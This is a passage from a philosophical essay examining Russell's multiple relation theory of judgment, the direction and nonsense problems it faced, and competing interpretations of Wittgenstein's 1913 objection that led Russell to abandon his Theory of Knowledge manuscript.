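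The bigger change is that Othello's belief is no longer simple. It now contains "there is" and "and", and these words are essential. Without them, believing would join Othello to Desdemona, P₁, Cassio and P₂, and it would join him to the same things if he believed that Cassio loves Desdemona. The two beliefs differ because the first pairs Desdemona with P₁ and Cassio with P₂, while the second pairs her with P₂ and him with P₁. Only a compound judgment, with one part about her and one part about him, can keep the pairs separate.

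A person who believes that it is raining and that it is cold presumably has two beliefs, so we don't need to find an object called "and" for him to be related to. Othello's compound judgment can't be split into two simple ones this way. Suppose he believes that there is a complex in which Desdemona has the lover's position, and also that there is a complex in which Cassio has the beloved's position. Both beliefs would be true if Desdemona loved only Othello and somebody else, such as Bianca, loved Cassio. Othello has to believe that one complex satisfies both conditions, so the "and" has to stay inside what he believes, after "there is".

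By 1913, Russell therefore needed an account of judgments that contain "and" and "there is" to explain even the belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. He had planned to treat compound judgments in a third part of the book, but he stopped at the end of the second, "Atomic Propositional Thought". This gap would have been less serious in 1912, when he could have said that the theory worked for simple beliefs and that he would extend it to others later.

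### Landini's defence

Landini argues that Russell had the means to fill the gap. If "that Desdemona loves Cassio" is a disguised description of a complex, as he holds, the narrow direction problem is to find a description that fits Desdemona's love for Cassio and could not also fit Cassio's love for Desdemona. "The complex made up of Desdemona, loving and Cassio" is no good, because it would fit either. Position relations supply what is missing, and Landini defines truth for this case roughly as follows:

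"Desdemona loves Cassio" is true if there is exactly one complex γ such that Desdemona has P₁ to γ and Cassio has P₂ to γ.

We should expect the words "there is exactly one" from the theory of descriptions. On this reading, it is not a defect that a short sentence turns out to involve "there is" and "and", because many short sentences do under Russell's analysis.

Landini also explains how compound sentences could be true or false. "Desdemona does not love Cassio" is true if there isn't exactly one complex that fits the description. We can assert "If Desdemona loves Cassio, then Iago is honest" without believing either half, so the analysis can't assume that anybody believes them. Landini replaces believing with understanding, which for Russell was another relation between a mind and several objects. The conditional then means that if there is a complex of the kind described for Desdemona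 and Cassio, there is also a complex corresponding to somebody's understanding that Iago is honest. A mind doesn't have to be related to an object named "if" or "not". Landini adds that "and" and "or" present no new difficulty, because they can be defined using "if" and "not".

Herbert Hochberg had objected that attempts of this kind lead to an infinite regress. To say when "Desdemona loves Cassio" is true, we use another sentence, "Desdemona has P₁ to γ", and we seem to need a further sentence to say when that one is true. Landini replies that the two sentences don't need the same treatment. Since the terms of P₁ cannot change places, "Desdemona has P₁ to γ" is true if there is a complex corresponding to someone's understanding of it, and no further positions are needed. This seems a good answer as long as we accept position relations as basic. We can't then explain the lover's position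 as the position of whoever does the loving, because we would be using the direction of loving to explain itself.

Landini's reading gives Russell a consistent way to say which fact would make each sentence true, but it also makes the theory much less of a theory of belief. Landini says that the aim of the theory in *Principia Mathematica* was to say when sentences are true, and that Russell never analysed reports such as "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio", either in print or in the 1913 manuscript. Landini constructs a definition for the report that somebody believes a thing to be red, where a mind, the thing, redness and a logical form can all be terms of one relation.

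Othello's belief is harder to explain because it is false. Understanding that Desdemona has the lover's position in γ would relate Othello to Desdemona, to P₁ and to γ. But Desdemona does not love Cassio, so there is no γ for him to be related to. The definition of truth still works, since it makes the sentence false. But Othello really does have the belief, and Russell's original question was what Othello is related to when he believes it. If he has a general belief that there is some complex in which Desdemona and Cassio have these positions, then we need to know what the objects of a general belief are. Landini's definitions specify when such a belief would be true, but not what its objects are.

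Hochberg (2000), in *Propositions, Truth, and Belief*, argues that Russell brought propositions back in the manuscript, as what remains of a judgment when we disregard who is judging and whether he believes, doubts or merely understands. The proposition that A and B are similar would be the fact that somebody has some such relation to A, B, similarity and the form. A proposition of this kind could not give Othello's belief its direction. Russell obtains it by abstracting from judgments, so it can be about Desdemona's loving Cassio only if the judgments already are.

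The 1913 repair also affects what a belief report must contain. In 1912 Russell could claim that "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" only seems to need a sentence after "that", and that the full version would mention Othello, believing and three objects. The 1913 version in full is "Othello believes that there is a complex in which Desdemona has the lover's position and Cassio has the beloved's". A complete sentence, longer than the original one, still follows "that", and Russell had not shown how to replace it with a list.

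## What stops the theory from allowing judgments that are nonsense?

With position relations, Russell could say which person in Othello's belief is the lover and which is the beloved. He also had to explain why one of the objects of the belief must be a relation. On the 1912 theory, believing relates Othello to Desdemona, loving and Cassio, and loving is one more object alongside the two people. But if loving enters the belief just by being an object that Othello has in mind, it is hard to see why Iago could not take its place:

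B(Othello, Desdemona, Iago, Cassio).

"Desdemona Iagos Cassio" is not a statement, not even a false one, so there is nothing for Othello to believe.

Griffin calls this the wide direction problem. In the narrow problem, Othello could hold either of the two beliefs, and Russell only had to tell them apart. In the wide problem, one of the supposed beliefs is impossible to hold, so Russell also had to rule it out.

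### A person in the place of a relation

Wittgenstein's example in the *Notes on Logic* was "this table penholders the book". Connelly (2012), in *On "Props", Wittgenstein's June 1913 Letter, and Russell's "Paralysis"*, suggests that Wittgenstein made it from "the book is on the table" in two steps. If we exchange the book and the table, we get "the table is on the book", which is probably false but makes sense. This kind of exchange causes the narrow problem. If we then replace "is on" with the noun "penholder", we get Wittgenstein's nonsensical sentence.

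Johnston's *Russell, Wittgenstein and Synthesis in Thought* explains why Russell found such cases hard to exclude. Russell sorted entities by the ways they can occur in a complex. Loving can relate other things, as it does in Desdemona's love for Othello, or it can be one of the things that another relation relates. Iago can only be one of the things related, so there could be no complex in which he relates Desdemona to Cassio. In Othello's belief, however, believing does the relating, and loving is one of the things it relates. Since Iago can also be one of those things, nothing in his nature prevents him from replacing loving in the belief.

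Johnston relies on the general principle that if two entities can occur in complexes in the same way, one can replace the other wherever the other occurs in that way. He grants that Russell did not recognize this principle in 1913 and wrote things that conflict with it, but argues that Russell's account of complexes committed him to it. By 1918 Russell was reasoning as the principle requires. He told his audience that a report of Othello's belief must have a verb, not a noun, where "loves" stands. He said his old theory had been "a little unduly simple" because it put loving on a level with Desdemona and Cassio.

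Russell's definition of truth makes the problem worse because it counts a belief as false whenever its objects do not form a complex by themselves. Desdemona, Iago and Cassio do not form one, since none of them can relate the other two. So the definition would count Othello's supposed belief about the three of them as false, just like his belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. But only the belief about loving could have been true, and the definition does not capture this difference.

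Russell would have had trouble accepting that people can judge nonsense. He no longer thought that propositions exist independently, and he explained talk of propositions in terms of judgments. If people could judge nonsense, there would be nonsensical propositions, which his logic did not allow. Griffin considers whether Russell could have accepted that people believe nonsense, and remarks that they do so very often if the positivists, who dismissed much of metaphysics as meaningless, were right. But it is doubtful that anyone believes nonsense in the relevant way. A man who trusts his professor might believe that a sentence in her lecture is true even though it is meaningless, but his belief makes sense because it is about the sentence.

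### "Mortality is Socrates"

Wittgenstein raised the problem before Russell began the *Theory of Knowledge* manuscript, in a letter that a Cambridge handout, *The Tractatus Lecture 4*, dates to 16 January 1913. The letter is about the sentence "Socrates is mortal", which Wittgenstein had previously analysed into Socrates, mortality and a form that we might express as "something has some property". On this analysis "Socrates" and "mortality" are both names, and nothing determines which name goes in which of the form's two places. If we put them in the wrong way round, we get "Mortality is Socrates".

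Wittgenstein wrote that he would then need a theory of types to show that this is nonsense. A theory of types divides entities into kinds and specifies which combinations make sense. Russell had one, but Wittgenstein wrote, in a passage Griffin quotes, "I think that there cannot be different Types of things!" He thought a proper account of symbols would make every theory of types unnecessary.

Wittgenstein's new analysis divided "Socrates is mortal" into "Socrates" and "something is mortal". The second part is not a name, but we can think of it as having a gap that a name could fill. "Socrates" has no gap, so nobody can fit the two together the wrong way round. Wittgenstein treated relations similarly. "Desdemona loves Cassio" would divide into "Desdemona", "Cassio" and "something loves something", rather than into three names and a form.

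This analysis doesn't explain how "Something is mortal", which is already a complete sentence and true or false by itself, can be merely one part of "Socrates is mortal". Wittgenstein said only that he did not think "Something is mortal" was complex. But he was right about the analysis he had given up. Once "mortality" is the name of one more object, that analysis no longer shows how "mortality" differs from "Socrates", and we have to add a rule to distinguish them.

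### Adding the form

Russell's remedy in *Theory of Knowledge* was close to the analysis Wittgenstein had abandoned. This may be why Wittgenstein told him in May 1913, as Russell reported to his friend Ottoline Morrell, that he "had tried my view and knew it wouldn't work".

Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Understanding 1* (2022) transcribes a passage in which Russell asks which objects we must be acquainted with, meaning directly aware of, to understand "A and B are similar". We need acquaintance with A, B and similarity, but we cannot need acquaintance with the complex of A's being similar to B, since the proposition may be false. Russell thought that we also need acquaintance with the form "something and something have some relation", and he could not find a fifth object.

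He then appealed to a principle: the objects with which we must be acquainted when we understand, and only those, are the ones that understanding relates us to. Since he thought that all the other attitudes presuppose understanding, believing relates us to them as well. If F stands for the form "something has some relation to something", Othello's belief becomes

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio, F).

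Russell said he added the form to explain how the parts of a judgment are united. Since thinking that A and B are similar cannot make them so, he held that we unite A, B and similarity in thought by bringing them into relation with the form. According to *Wrinch nonsense and the multiple relation theory of judgment*, Russell never explicitly discussed the problem of nonsense, though Dorothy Wrinch later did. But Griffin thinks it highly probable that Russell added the form to solve that problem. The form might help because there is one for complexes in which a relation relates two things, but none for complexes in which a person relates two other people, since no such complexes could exist. Othello cannot be acquainted with a form that does not exist, and Iago does not fit the place for the relation in the form that does.

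The form also has to exist when the belief is false. Russell secured this by identifying the form with the very general fact that something has some relation to something. Desdemona loves Othello, so this fact exists whatever she feels about Cassio. Hochberg points out the odd consequence that a form can exist only if there is at least one complex of that form. If no relation ever joined exactly nine things, there would be no form for nine-term complexes, and on Russell's theory nobody could believe, even falsely, that nine things were related in that way.

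### If the form is a further thing

If believing relates Othello to the form, the form seems to be a fourth object of his belief, alongside Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The form is useful only if the other three fit into it in the right way, with loving in the place for the relation and Desdemona and Cassio in the places for the things it relates. Someone who reads out "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" and then adds "something has some relation to something" has at most made that general claim, and has still not said that Desdemona loves Cassio.

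We could try to add what is missing. Let F₂ be the way in which two things and a relation fit into a form such as F. We then have

Desdemona, loving, Cassio, F, F₂.

But F₂ is useful only if the first four items fit into it, with F in the place for the form and loving in the place for the relation. So we have to add F₃, the way in which two things, a relation and a form fit into F₂:

Desdemona, loving, Cassio, F, F₂, F₃.

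Now we have to explain how the first five items fit into F₃. Each addition makes the list longer, and we are no closer to saying that Desdemona loves Cassio.

Russell had used this argument himself in two manuscripts, from 1904 and 1912, which Klement (2015) quotes in *The Constituents of the Propositions of Logic*. In the 1912 manuscript, an abandoned paper called "What is Logic?", he wrote that the form of a complex is "not a constituent, but the way the constituents are put together", and that making it a constituent would lead to an endless regress. Less than a year later he made the form a term of the relation of judging.

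Russell did not exactly contradict himself. The 1912 argument shows that the form of a complex cannot be a constituent of that complex. F is the form of the complex that would make Othello's belief true, but Russell put it in a different complex, Othello's believing. He could also say that believing itself joins Othello to all four objects, so F₂ is not needed.

This reply explains what holds Othello's state of believing together, but not how loving comes to fill the place for the relation in F. If Russell says that believing puts it there, F is unnecessary, because believing could then have given loving the right role with respect to Desdemona and Cassio without any form. But Russell added the form because he had decided that believing could not do this.

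A diagram in the manuscript shows how hard it was for Russell to avoid the problem. He drew lines from the person who understands to A, B, similarity and the form. He also drew lines from the form to the other three objects, and from similarity to A and B, and called these relations too. Perovic argues that these further lines can't be separate relations that actually relate those objects. If the line from similarity to A and B stood for such a relation, A and B would be similar, and we could understand only true propositions. She concludes that all the lines together represent one complicated relation of understanding. That makes the theory consistent, but Russell had set out to discover the nature of this "comprehensive relation", and the diagram shows only that it has to connect its objects in the right way.

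Johnston has a shorter argument, which does not depend on a regress. If we replace loving with Iago in the new version of the theory, we get

B(Othello, Desdemona, Iago, Cassio, F).

This combination still contains the form, but it is not a belief that anything is so. The presence of the form therefore cannot be what makes Othello's original state such a belief.

A defender of Russell will say, correctly, that Iago doesn't fit into F, but we already knew that Iago cannot relate Desdemona to Cassio. Russell needed to explain why nobody can believe that he does, and adding an object that Iago doesn't fit does not explain this. Similarly, packing assembly instructions in the box with the shelves does not assemble the bookcase. The customer can follow the instructions only because she understands them, and understanding was what Russell wanted to explain.

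### If the form is not a thing

Wittgenstein wrote in the *Notes on Logic* that "there is no thing which is the form of a proposition", and no name of a form either. He concluded, against Russell's theory, that a relation which holds between things cannot sometimes hold between forms and things. Believing relates Othello to Desdemona, who is a thing. If the form F is not a thing, believing cannot also relate Othello to F, and the objects of his belief are only Desdemona, loving and Cassio, as in Russell's 1912 theory.

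Wittgenstein denied that forms are things because of how he thought sentences express relations. He argued that "R" does not work as a name in "a R b", although the sentence looks like three names in a row. The fact that "R" occurs between "a" and "b" expresses the relation. Because this is a fact about how the signs are arranged, we cannot take it out of the sentence and add it to a list of signs. On his view, to understand the form of such sentences is to know that they agree with the facts if the first thing has the relation to the second, and otherwise disagree with them. Someone who knows this has learned how to use sentences of a certain kind, and need not be acquainted with a special object.

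Russell was uncertain what forms were. Klement points out that Russell denied in the manuscript that logic is about any definite entities, but also wanted a form to be more than an "incomplete symbol", his term for a phrase that stands for nothing by itself. Russell took forms to be simple, and wondered why it would then be so inappropriate to give them names such as "John" and "Peter". He put this question aside because his book was about knowledge, not logic.

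Russell identified the form with a general fact, perhaps hoping that it could be a term of believing and still unite the other terms. But if this fact is simple, it is hard to see how it could have places for other things to fill. Russell needed these places, since he wrote that similarity has a different relation to the form than A and B do. We can restore them by describing F as the fact that something has some relation to something. But then a complete sentence again follows "that", and we can ask how its parts fit together, as we did with "Desdemona loves Cassio".

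### Restricting the objects of judgment

Russell could also leave forms out and restrict the objects of judging directly. He might say that in

B(Othello, x, y, z)

y can only be a relation, and x and z can only be things that y could relate. Membership has a restriction of this sort, since a class cannot be a member of a person. In the same way, believing could not relate Othello to Desdemona, Iago and Cassio, because Iago is not a relation.

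Connelly reports that Peter Hanks and Christopher Pincock both think Russell could easily have answered the charge of nonsense with such restrictions. Hanks (2007), in *How Wittgenstein defeated Russell's multiple relation theory of judgment*, argues that Wittgenstein's objection was a form of the problem of the unity of the proposition. Interpreters still disagree about whether Wittgenstein's June 1913 letter to Russell was aimed at these restrictions.

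Griffin notes that in *Principia Mathematica*, two entities belong to the same type if both can be arguments of a single function, or roughly, if both can fill the blanks in one incomplete sentence. Socrates and mortality both seem to be arguments of judging. If that puts them in the same type, Russell cannot exclude "Mortality is Socrates" by saying they differ in type. Griffin thinks Russell could have overcome this technical problem by changing his definitions and treating universals, such as mortality and loving, as a separate category. That seems right, since a relation can take different kinds of things in its different places.

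It is less clear that the restriction explains anything. We know that y has to be a relation because we can see that "Desdemona loves Cassio" makes sense and "Desdemona Iagos Cassio" does not, and we choose the restriction to fit. We can explain the restriction on membership by saying what a class is, since a class has members and a person does not. The only explanation for the restriction on judging seems to be that what a person judges has to be something that could be so. But this requirement applies to what Othello judges as a whole, and Russell denied that there is any such whole.

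Russell could reasonably reply that explanations come to an end, and that judging by its nature takes these objects and no others. A philosopher who thinks that we judge propositions, meaning entities that can be true or false, also has to say without much explanation that we judge propositions and not tables. But she has to say this only once, whereas Russell has to say something different for each kind of judgment.

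### Beliefs of different lengths

Othello might believe that Cassio is handsome, that Desdemona loves Cassio, or that Desdemona gave Cassio the handkerchief. Without forms, these beliefs would be

B(Othello, Cassio, handsomeness)

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio)

B(Othello, Desdemona, giving, the handkerchief, Cassio).

Believing has three terms in the first case, four in the second and five in the third. Adding a form to each belief raises each number by one, so they still differ. Betweenness, which Russell used as a model for believing, always has three terms. Wittgenstein remarked that if every proposition with several arguments expressed a relation, judging would have to hold between "an arbitrary number of things", and he took this as a reason to think that some of these propositions don't express relations.

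Russell accepted the variation. In a passage that Inquiry Into Inquiry transcribes, he wrote that the structure of an understanding "varies according to the proposition understood". If each relation has a fixed number of terms, there are many relations of judging, one for each number of terms.

Restrictions on the objects increase the number of judging relations again, because two beliefs of the same length can need different restrictions. Klement mentions one of Russell's own examples, "priority implies diversity", which means roughly that if one thing comes before another, they are two things. A person who believes this is related to priority, implying and diversity, just as Othello is related to Desdemona, loving and Cassio. Both beliefs have a relation in the middle, but priority and diversity are also relations. Nobody could believe that priority implies diversity if the outer places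 were restricted to people and other particular things, but if we allow relations there, we have to explain why Othello can't believe that priority loves diversity. We therefore need either a second relation of judging or a restriction that depends on which relation is in the middle.

It is then hard to say why all these relations count as judging. We do not learn the word "believes" again for each length of sentence. A child who understands "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" will also understand a report about the handkerchief, if she knows what giving is. We can also say that Othello believes everything Iago tells him without asking how many terms each claim involves. The natural explanation is that in every case somebody takes something to be so, however many constituents are needed to specify it. A philosopher who accepts propositions as entities can easily say this, because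 on her view judging always has two terms, the person and the proposition, and only the proposition varies in length.

Judging might be a single relation with no fixed number of terms, just as sharing a house seems to be the same relation whether two people do it or five. But then we could no longer state the restriction place by place. We would have to say more generally that one of the objects must be a relation, and that the others must be of the right number and kinds for it to relate. This condition holds exactly when the objects could form a complex. So to say which objects a person can judge about, we would again be using the idea of something that could be so.

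Even a satisfactory restriction would not explain what judging is. We can imagine a game in which each player has to recite a relation and things it could relate, in a fixed order, and then name the form. "Desdemona, loving, Cassio" followed by the name of the form is a legal move, but replacing "loving" with "Iago" makes it illegal. Reciting in this game has the same objects as judging has in Russell's 1913 theory and excludes the same nonsense. But a player who makes a legal move has not judged anything, so her move cannot be a mistake about Desdemona.

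Wittgenstein wrote that we can't report a judgment by mentioning only the constituents of what is judged, or its "constituents and form but not in the proper order". The proper order can't be the order of a list, because the player recites her list in a fixed order too. To report what Othello believes, we have to form the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" and use it to say what he takes to be true.

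## What exactly was the objection that made Russell give up?

Wittgenstein stated his objection in one sentence of a letter to Russell in June 1913. Historians agree about the wording and most of the dates, but not about what the sentence means or why it mattered so much to Russell.

### May to July 1913

On 20 May, while Russell was writing the first part of *Theory of Knowledge*, Wittgenstein brought him what Russell called a refutation of the theory of judgment "which I used to hold". Russell told Ottoline Morrell that Wittgenstein was right, but that the correction was "not very serious". He began writing about judgment on 24 May. Two days later he showed Wittgenstein a crucial part of the new work, probably the chapter in which he made the form an object of understanding. Wittgenstein said it was wrong. In letters that Griffin quotes, Russell told Morrell that he couldn't understand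 the objection, because Wittgenstein was "very inarticulate", but that he felt in his bones that Wittgenstein "must be right".

Russell kept writing. A day or so later he claimed to have recovered, and said that the criticisms, even if just, would not destroy the book's value. By 1 June he admitted that he had got over them only "superficially and by an act of will", and that the work had become "a task rather than a joy". He stopped on 6 June, at the end of the second part.

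Wittgenstein's letter arrived around the middle of June and also covered plans for Russell to have lunch with Wittgenstein's mother. Wittgenstein joined them for the lunch on 18 June, and Griffin thinks he and Russell almost certainly discussed the theory again that day. The next evening Russell wrote to Morrell that he had felt ready for suicide the day before. He said he had only just realized that Wittgenstein's attack was behind everything that had gone wrong lately, and that it probably made a large part of the book impossible "for years to come". On 22 July Wittgenstein wrote that he was sorry to hear that his objection "paralyses you", and that only "a correct theory of propositions" could remove it.

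Russell stopped writing before he received the letter, so it cannot explain why the manuscript breaks off where it does. Griffin thinks Russell stopped there because he could not see how to deal with the next topic, beliefs containing words such as "and" and "if". The letter may still explain why he never went back to the book. Wittgenstein wrote that he could "now" express his objection "exactly", so he was probably restating what he had failed to make clear on 26 May.

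### What Wittgenstein demanded

The letter is about the report "A judges that (say) a is in the relation R to b". Wittgenstein thought it obvious that if we analyse this report correctly, "aRb or not aRb" must follow from it directly, "without the use of any other premiss". So from

Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio

it must follow, with no further information, that

Either Desdemona loves Cassio or she does not.

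The second sentence is a tautology, true whatever the facts are, only because "Desdemona loves Cassio" makes sense. In standard logic a tautology follows from anything, even from "It is raining", which makes the demand look easy to meet. But "Either Desdemona Iagos Cassio or she does not" is meaningless, so it does not follow from anything. Wittgenstein was therefore asking for an analysis of the report that guarantees, by itself, that what Othello judges is either true or false. He was also using Russell's own formula. Segatto (2021), in *Judgment, Nonsense and the Unity of the Proposition*, points out that *Principia Mathematica* treats "φa or not φa" as another way of saying that "φa" makes sense.

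The ordinary English report meets the demand because it contains the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio". Russell's 1913 analysis replaces the sentence with names:

B(Othello, Desdemona, loving, Cassio, F).

This tells us that believing relates five things. We read it as a report of a sensible belief because we already know that loving is a relation, that Desdemona and Cassio are things it can relate, and that F is a form with places for all three. Suppose someone told us only that believing relates Othello to p, q, r and s. We could not infer "Either p bears q to r or it does not", because q might be Iago, who is a person and not a relation. We would also need a premise about what kinds of things p, q, r and s are.

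### A premise about kinds of things

Stephen Sommerville, in his 1979 doctoral thesis, and Griffin after him take the missing premise to be information of this sort. They connect it with theorem 13.3 of *Principia Mathematica*. Adapted to relations, the theorem is roughly that if "a has R to b" makes sense, then "x has R to y" makes sense exactly when x either is or is not a, and y either is or is not b. For example, if "Desdemona loves Othello" makes sense, then so does "Desdemona loves Cassio", because Cassio is not Othello. But in *Principia* it is nonsense to say either that loving is Othello or that it is not, so by the theorem "Desdemona loves loving" does not make sense.

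Griffin argues that Russell could not simply add the premise, because adding it means making another judgment, about which things loving can relate. In *Principia* that judgment belongs to a higher order than Othello's, and Russell had explained higher-order judgments in terms of the simplest ones. He would now need a higher-order judgment to explain one of the simplest. Sommerville called this circularity "vicious". If he and Griffin are right, the objection would have damaged the philosophical basis of *Principia* as well as a chapter of Russell's new book, which would explain why it paralysed him.

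Stevens (2003) replies in *Re-examining Russell's Paralysis* that there is no circle, because the argument confuses types with orders. Types depend on which things can sensibly be combined. For example, people can be brave, while qualities such as bravery can be virtues. Orders depend on what a statement generalizes about, and Russell used his theory of judgment to explain orders only. He and Whitehead argued for types separately in *Principia*, on the ground that an expression such as "x is brave" is incomplete until something definite replaces the "x". Excluding "Desdemona Iagos Cassio" requires a distinction of type, which Russell could draw before he said anything about judgment.

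The history supports Stevens, since Russell published a theory with both types and orders in 1908 without mentioning the multiple relation theory. Connelly (2009), in *Russell's "Paralysis"*, reports that Griffin has since conceded some of Stevens's objections and is no longer committed to the reading.

But if Russell already had types, it is puzzling that a premise about types troubled him. Stevens answers that for Russell a judgment consists of things, not words. Desdemona herself and loving itself are terms of Othello's belief, so the premise would have to divide the things in the world into kinds. Russell wanted logic to treat everything that exists alike, and he had adopted the multiple relation theory so that he could have orders of judgment without different sorts of entity. Stevens also cites a 1924 letter in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey told Wittgenstein that Russell still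 accepted only one point from Wittgenstein's work, that "it is nonsense to put an adjective where a substantive ought to be".

This reading faces a difficulty because Russell seems to have accepted a division among things before he stopped writing. Griffin quotes a chapter from just after the visit of 20 May, in which Russell says that subject and predicate "differ logically, and not merely as two particulars differ". Russell then continued the book for another two weeks.

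Connelly agrees with Sommerville and Griffin about the premise but not about the circle. He thinks Wittgenstein's complaint was that the inference should not need such a premise. "The book is on the table" entails "The book is on the table or it is not" without any statement about what sort of things books and tables are, so an analysis of judgment that requires such a statement must be wrong. This reading is close to the wording of the letter, and it fits the conversation of 26 May, which was about a chapter that relied on forms. Connelly has since defended it against nine other scholars in his book *Wittgenstein's Critique of Russell's Multiple Relation Theory of Judgement* (2025).

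However, Connelly's example begins with "The book is on the table", while Wittgenstein's begins with a report that somebody judges something. Russell could agree that "Desdemona loves Cassio" entails "Either she loves him or she does not" without an extra premise, but say that a report about Othello is a different sort of statement, and that what follows from it depends on what believing is. The inference Wittgenstein called obvious is obvious only to someone who already thinks that the report contains the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio". It is also hard to see why Russell should have despaired over an extra premise when he could have accepted a slightly clumsy theory.

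The theorem from *Principia* is a poor candidate for the premise. It begins "if 'a has R to b' makes sense", so we can use it to show that another sentence makes sense only if we already know that this one does. Connelly says only that the premise was more or less like the theorem, and a plain statement that loving is a relation between people would work better.

### Could any premise help?

Peter Hanks thinks that a premise about kinds cannot be the point of the objection. If it were, Russell could have replied that believing relates people only to suitable objects, and Hanks finds it "inconceivable" that Russell would not have thought of this reply. Connelly answers that Russell did think of it and rejected it, in the passage where he denies that understanding A, B and similarity can unite them. That passage does not seem to settle the matter, because a rule about which objects believing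 can take does not imply that believing unites them. Russell could deny that it does and still keep the rule.

On Hanks's reading, Wittgenstein was raising the problem of the unity of the proposition. Desdemona, loving and Cassio are three things, and three things are not true or false. Adding a premise that they are of the right kinds does not change this. Hanks relies on the passage in the *Notes on Logic* where Wittgenstein says that we have to mention a whole proposition. Wittgenstein then compares judging with denying, and says that however we explain "not-p", we must be able to say what is negated. We cannot deny a list, and Segatto, supporting Hanks, says that we cannot judge one either.

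Connelly objects that in the same passage Wittgenstein also complains about constituents that are "not in the proper order", and that the penholder example is about kinds. Wittgenstein does not seem to have separated unity from these other problems. Connelly also reports a different objection, from Christopher Pincock. On Russell's theory, Othello's judgment is true or false, not what he judges, so Desdemona, loving and Cassio do not have to form something true or false. This is a fair reply on Russell's behalf, and it makes Hanks's reading less plausible as an account of Russell's despair. Russell had known since 1903 that a list is not a proposition, and he had designed his theory to do without propositions. But the reply does not meet the demand in the letter. "Either Desdemona loves Cassio or she does not" is not about anybody's judgment, and Russell would still have to explain how it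 follows from a report of a judgment.

Segatto thinks that most interpreters have misunderstood what Wittgenstein meant by nonsense. The usual explanation is that "this table penholders the book" is nonsense because a noun stands where a verb should be. Following the philosopher James Conant, Segatto argues that Wittgenstein rejected this explanation. On Conant's view, we can tell what a word contributes to a sentence only if the sentence makes sense. If "penholders" really were working as a verb here, perhaps one meaning "holds as a penholder holds a pen", the sentence would make sense. If it isn't working as anything, the sentence contains no meanings that could clash. So there is no forbidden combination for a premise to exclude. On this reading, Wittgenstein's point was that a person can judge only what already makes sense, so a theory of judging cannot explain what it is to make sense.

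Segatto notes that Wittgenstein changed his wording. In the *Notes on Logic*, he required "every right theory of judgment" to exclude nonsense. In the later *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, he required this of the correct explanation of the form of "A judges p". He was now asking for an analysis of a kind of sentence instead of a theory of judgment. His July 1913 letter telling Russell that a correct theory of propositions was needed already points in this direction.

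The letter of January 1913 does not fit this reading so well. Wittgenstein worried there about substituting "Socrates" and "mortality" the wrong way round, which sounds very much like putting meaningful words in forbidden places. He may have reached the view that Segatto describes only after his dispute with Russell. That view is also about words, while Russell's theory is about things. Even if "Desdemona Iagos Cassio" has no meaningful parts, Iago exists, and we can still ask what prevents believing from relating Othello to Desdemona, Iago and Cassio. Segatto can reply that nobody who started from sentences that make sense would ask this, but Russell deliberately started from things.

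### "Props" and the last pages of the manuscript

Rosalind Carey looks for the premise in working notes that Russell headed "Props". In these notes he tried to replace the form with what he called a neutral fact. He thought that A, B and the relation "to the left of" must be connected somehow, whether or not A is to the left of B, and this connection is the neutral fact. It is a constituent of the positive fact if A is to the left of B, and of the negative fact if A is not. Judging involves only the neutral fact, which exists either way, so a false judgment does not require a false fact.

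According to Connelly's review of Carey's 2007 book, Carey takes the "premiss" in the letter to be the claim that there is a neutral fact. She thinks that by the time the letter came, Russell had already seen his real problem, which was to explain how a judgment can be true and can also be false. He was unwilling to solve it by leaving the believer out of the analysis, as she thinks Wittgenstein wanted, so he gave up the book and hoped someone would later find the right account of belief. The best evidence for this reading is that Russell went on defending versions of the multiple relation theory until 1918. Anyone who thinks Wittgenstein refuted the theory outright in June 1913 has to explain why Russell kept defending it.

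Connelly has two good objections to Carey's use of the notes. First, Carey takes Russell to be considering a relation between a person and a single proposition, but Russell wrote that judgment "will still be a multiple relation". Carey misquotes the sentence, replacing "multiple" with "neutral". Second, Russell showed Wittgenstein the chapter on forms on 26 May, not the notes. Connelly thinks Russell wrote the notes just afterwards, to try to save the theory without forms. This date is partly guesswork. The notes begin on the back of a discarded page that Russell probably wrote on 24 May, and an editor of the manuscript places them in the third week of the month.

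Wittgenstein's objection applies to neutral facts whether or not he had heard of them. There is no neutral fact about Desdemona, Iago and Cassio, because Iago is not a relation that Desdemona could either bear or fail to bear to Cassio. To know that there is a neutral fact about Desdemona, loving and Cassio, we must already know that either she loves him or she does not, but that was supposed to follow without another premise.

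Pincock thinks Russell found the fatal problem himself. It concerns the position relations Russell had introduced to tell the lover from the beloved. As Connelly explains Pincock's argument, a belief analysed in this way seems to have parts that are themselves wholes, such as Desdemona's having the lover's position in a complex. When the belief is false, at least one of these wholes does not exist, so Russell needs false propositions again. He noticed the difficulty 21 pages before the manuscript ends.

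This could explain why Russell stopped before the letter reached him, but it does not explain the letter, which has nothing to do with positions. The problem also does not seem to have alarmed Russell at first. In a letter postmarked 31 May, which Griffin quotes, he called his chapter on the definition of truth "rather good" and "a great advance" on what he had written before.

### How much damage the objection did

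Interpreters disagree partly because some are asking what Wittgenstein meant and others why Russell gave up. Stevens says he is asking the second question, and he doubts that Russell and Wittgenstein agreed about what was important in the objection. Connelly's account of the letter could therefore be correct even though it does not explain Russell's despair, and Pincock could be right about what discouraged Russell even though Wittgenstein never mentioned it. By June Russell had several unsolved problems, and he believed Wittgenstein's criticism even when he could not follow it, so perhaps no single argument made him stop.

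On all these readings, Russell had not shown how to report Othello's belief by naming only its objects and their form. He also needed a premise about kinds, a neutral fact, or a whole such as Desdemona's having the lover's position. Each addition either brings back the sort of whole that Russell wanted to avoid or assumes that "Desdemona loves Cassio" is true or false.

Whether anyone could repair the theory depends on which reading of the objection is right. If Sommerville and Griffin are right, Russell could not repair it while he used it to support *Principia*, but a philosopher with no interest in orders of judgment could ignore the circularity. If Stevens is right, a repair requires admitting that things and relations differ in kind, which many philosophers believe anyway. On Connelly's reading, one might make the restriction on objects part of the definition of believing, and then argue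 that it is part of the correct analysis rather than an extra premise. Carey's reading allows that a better account of belief might work, and Pincock's that a better account of which fact makes a belief true might. But if Hanks or Segatto is right, no restriction on the objects will help, because we must start with something that can be true or false and cannot construct it out of objects.

Even then, Russell would not have to accept propositions as entities again, because Wittgenstein's demand is only about what follows from a report.

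## What did Wittgenstein put in place of Russell's theory?

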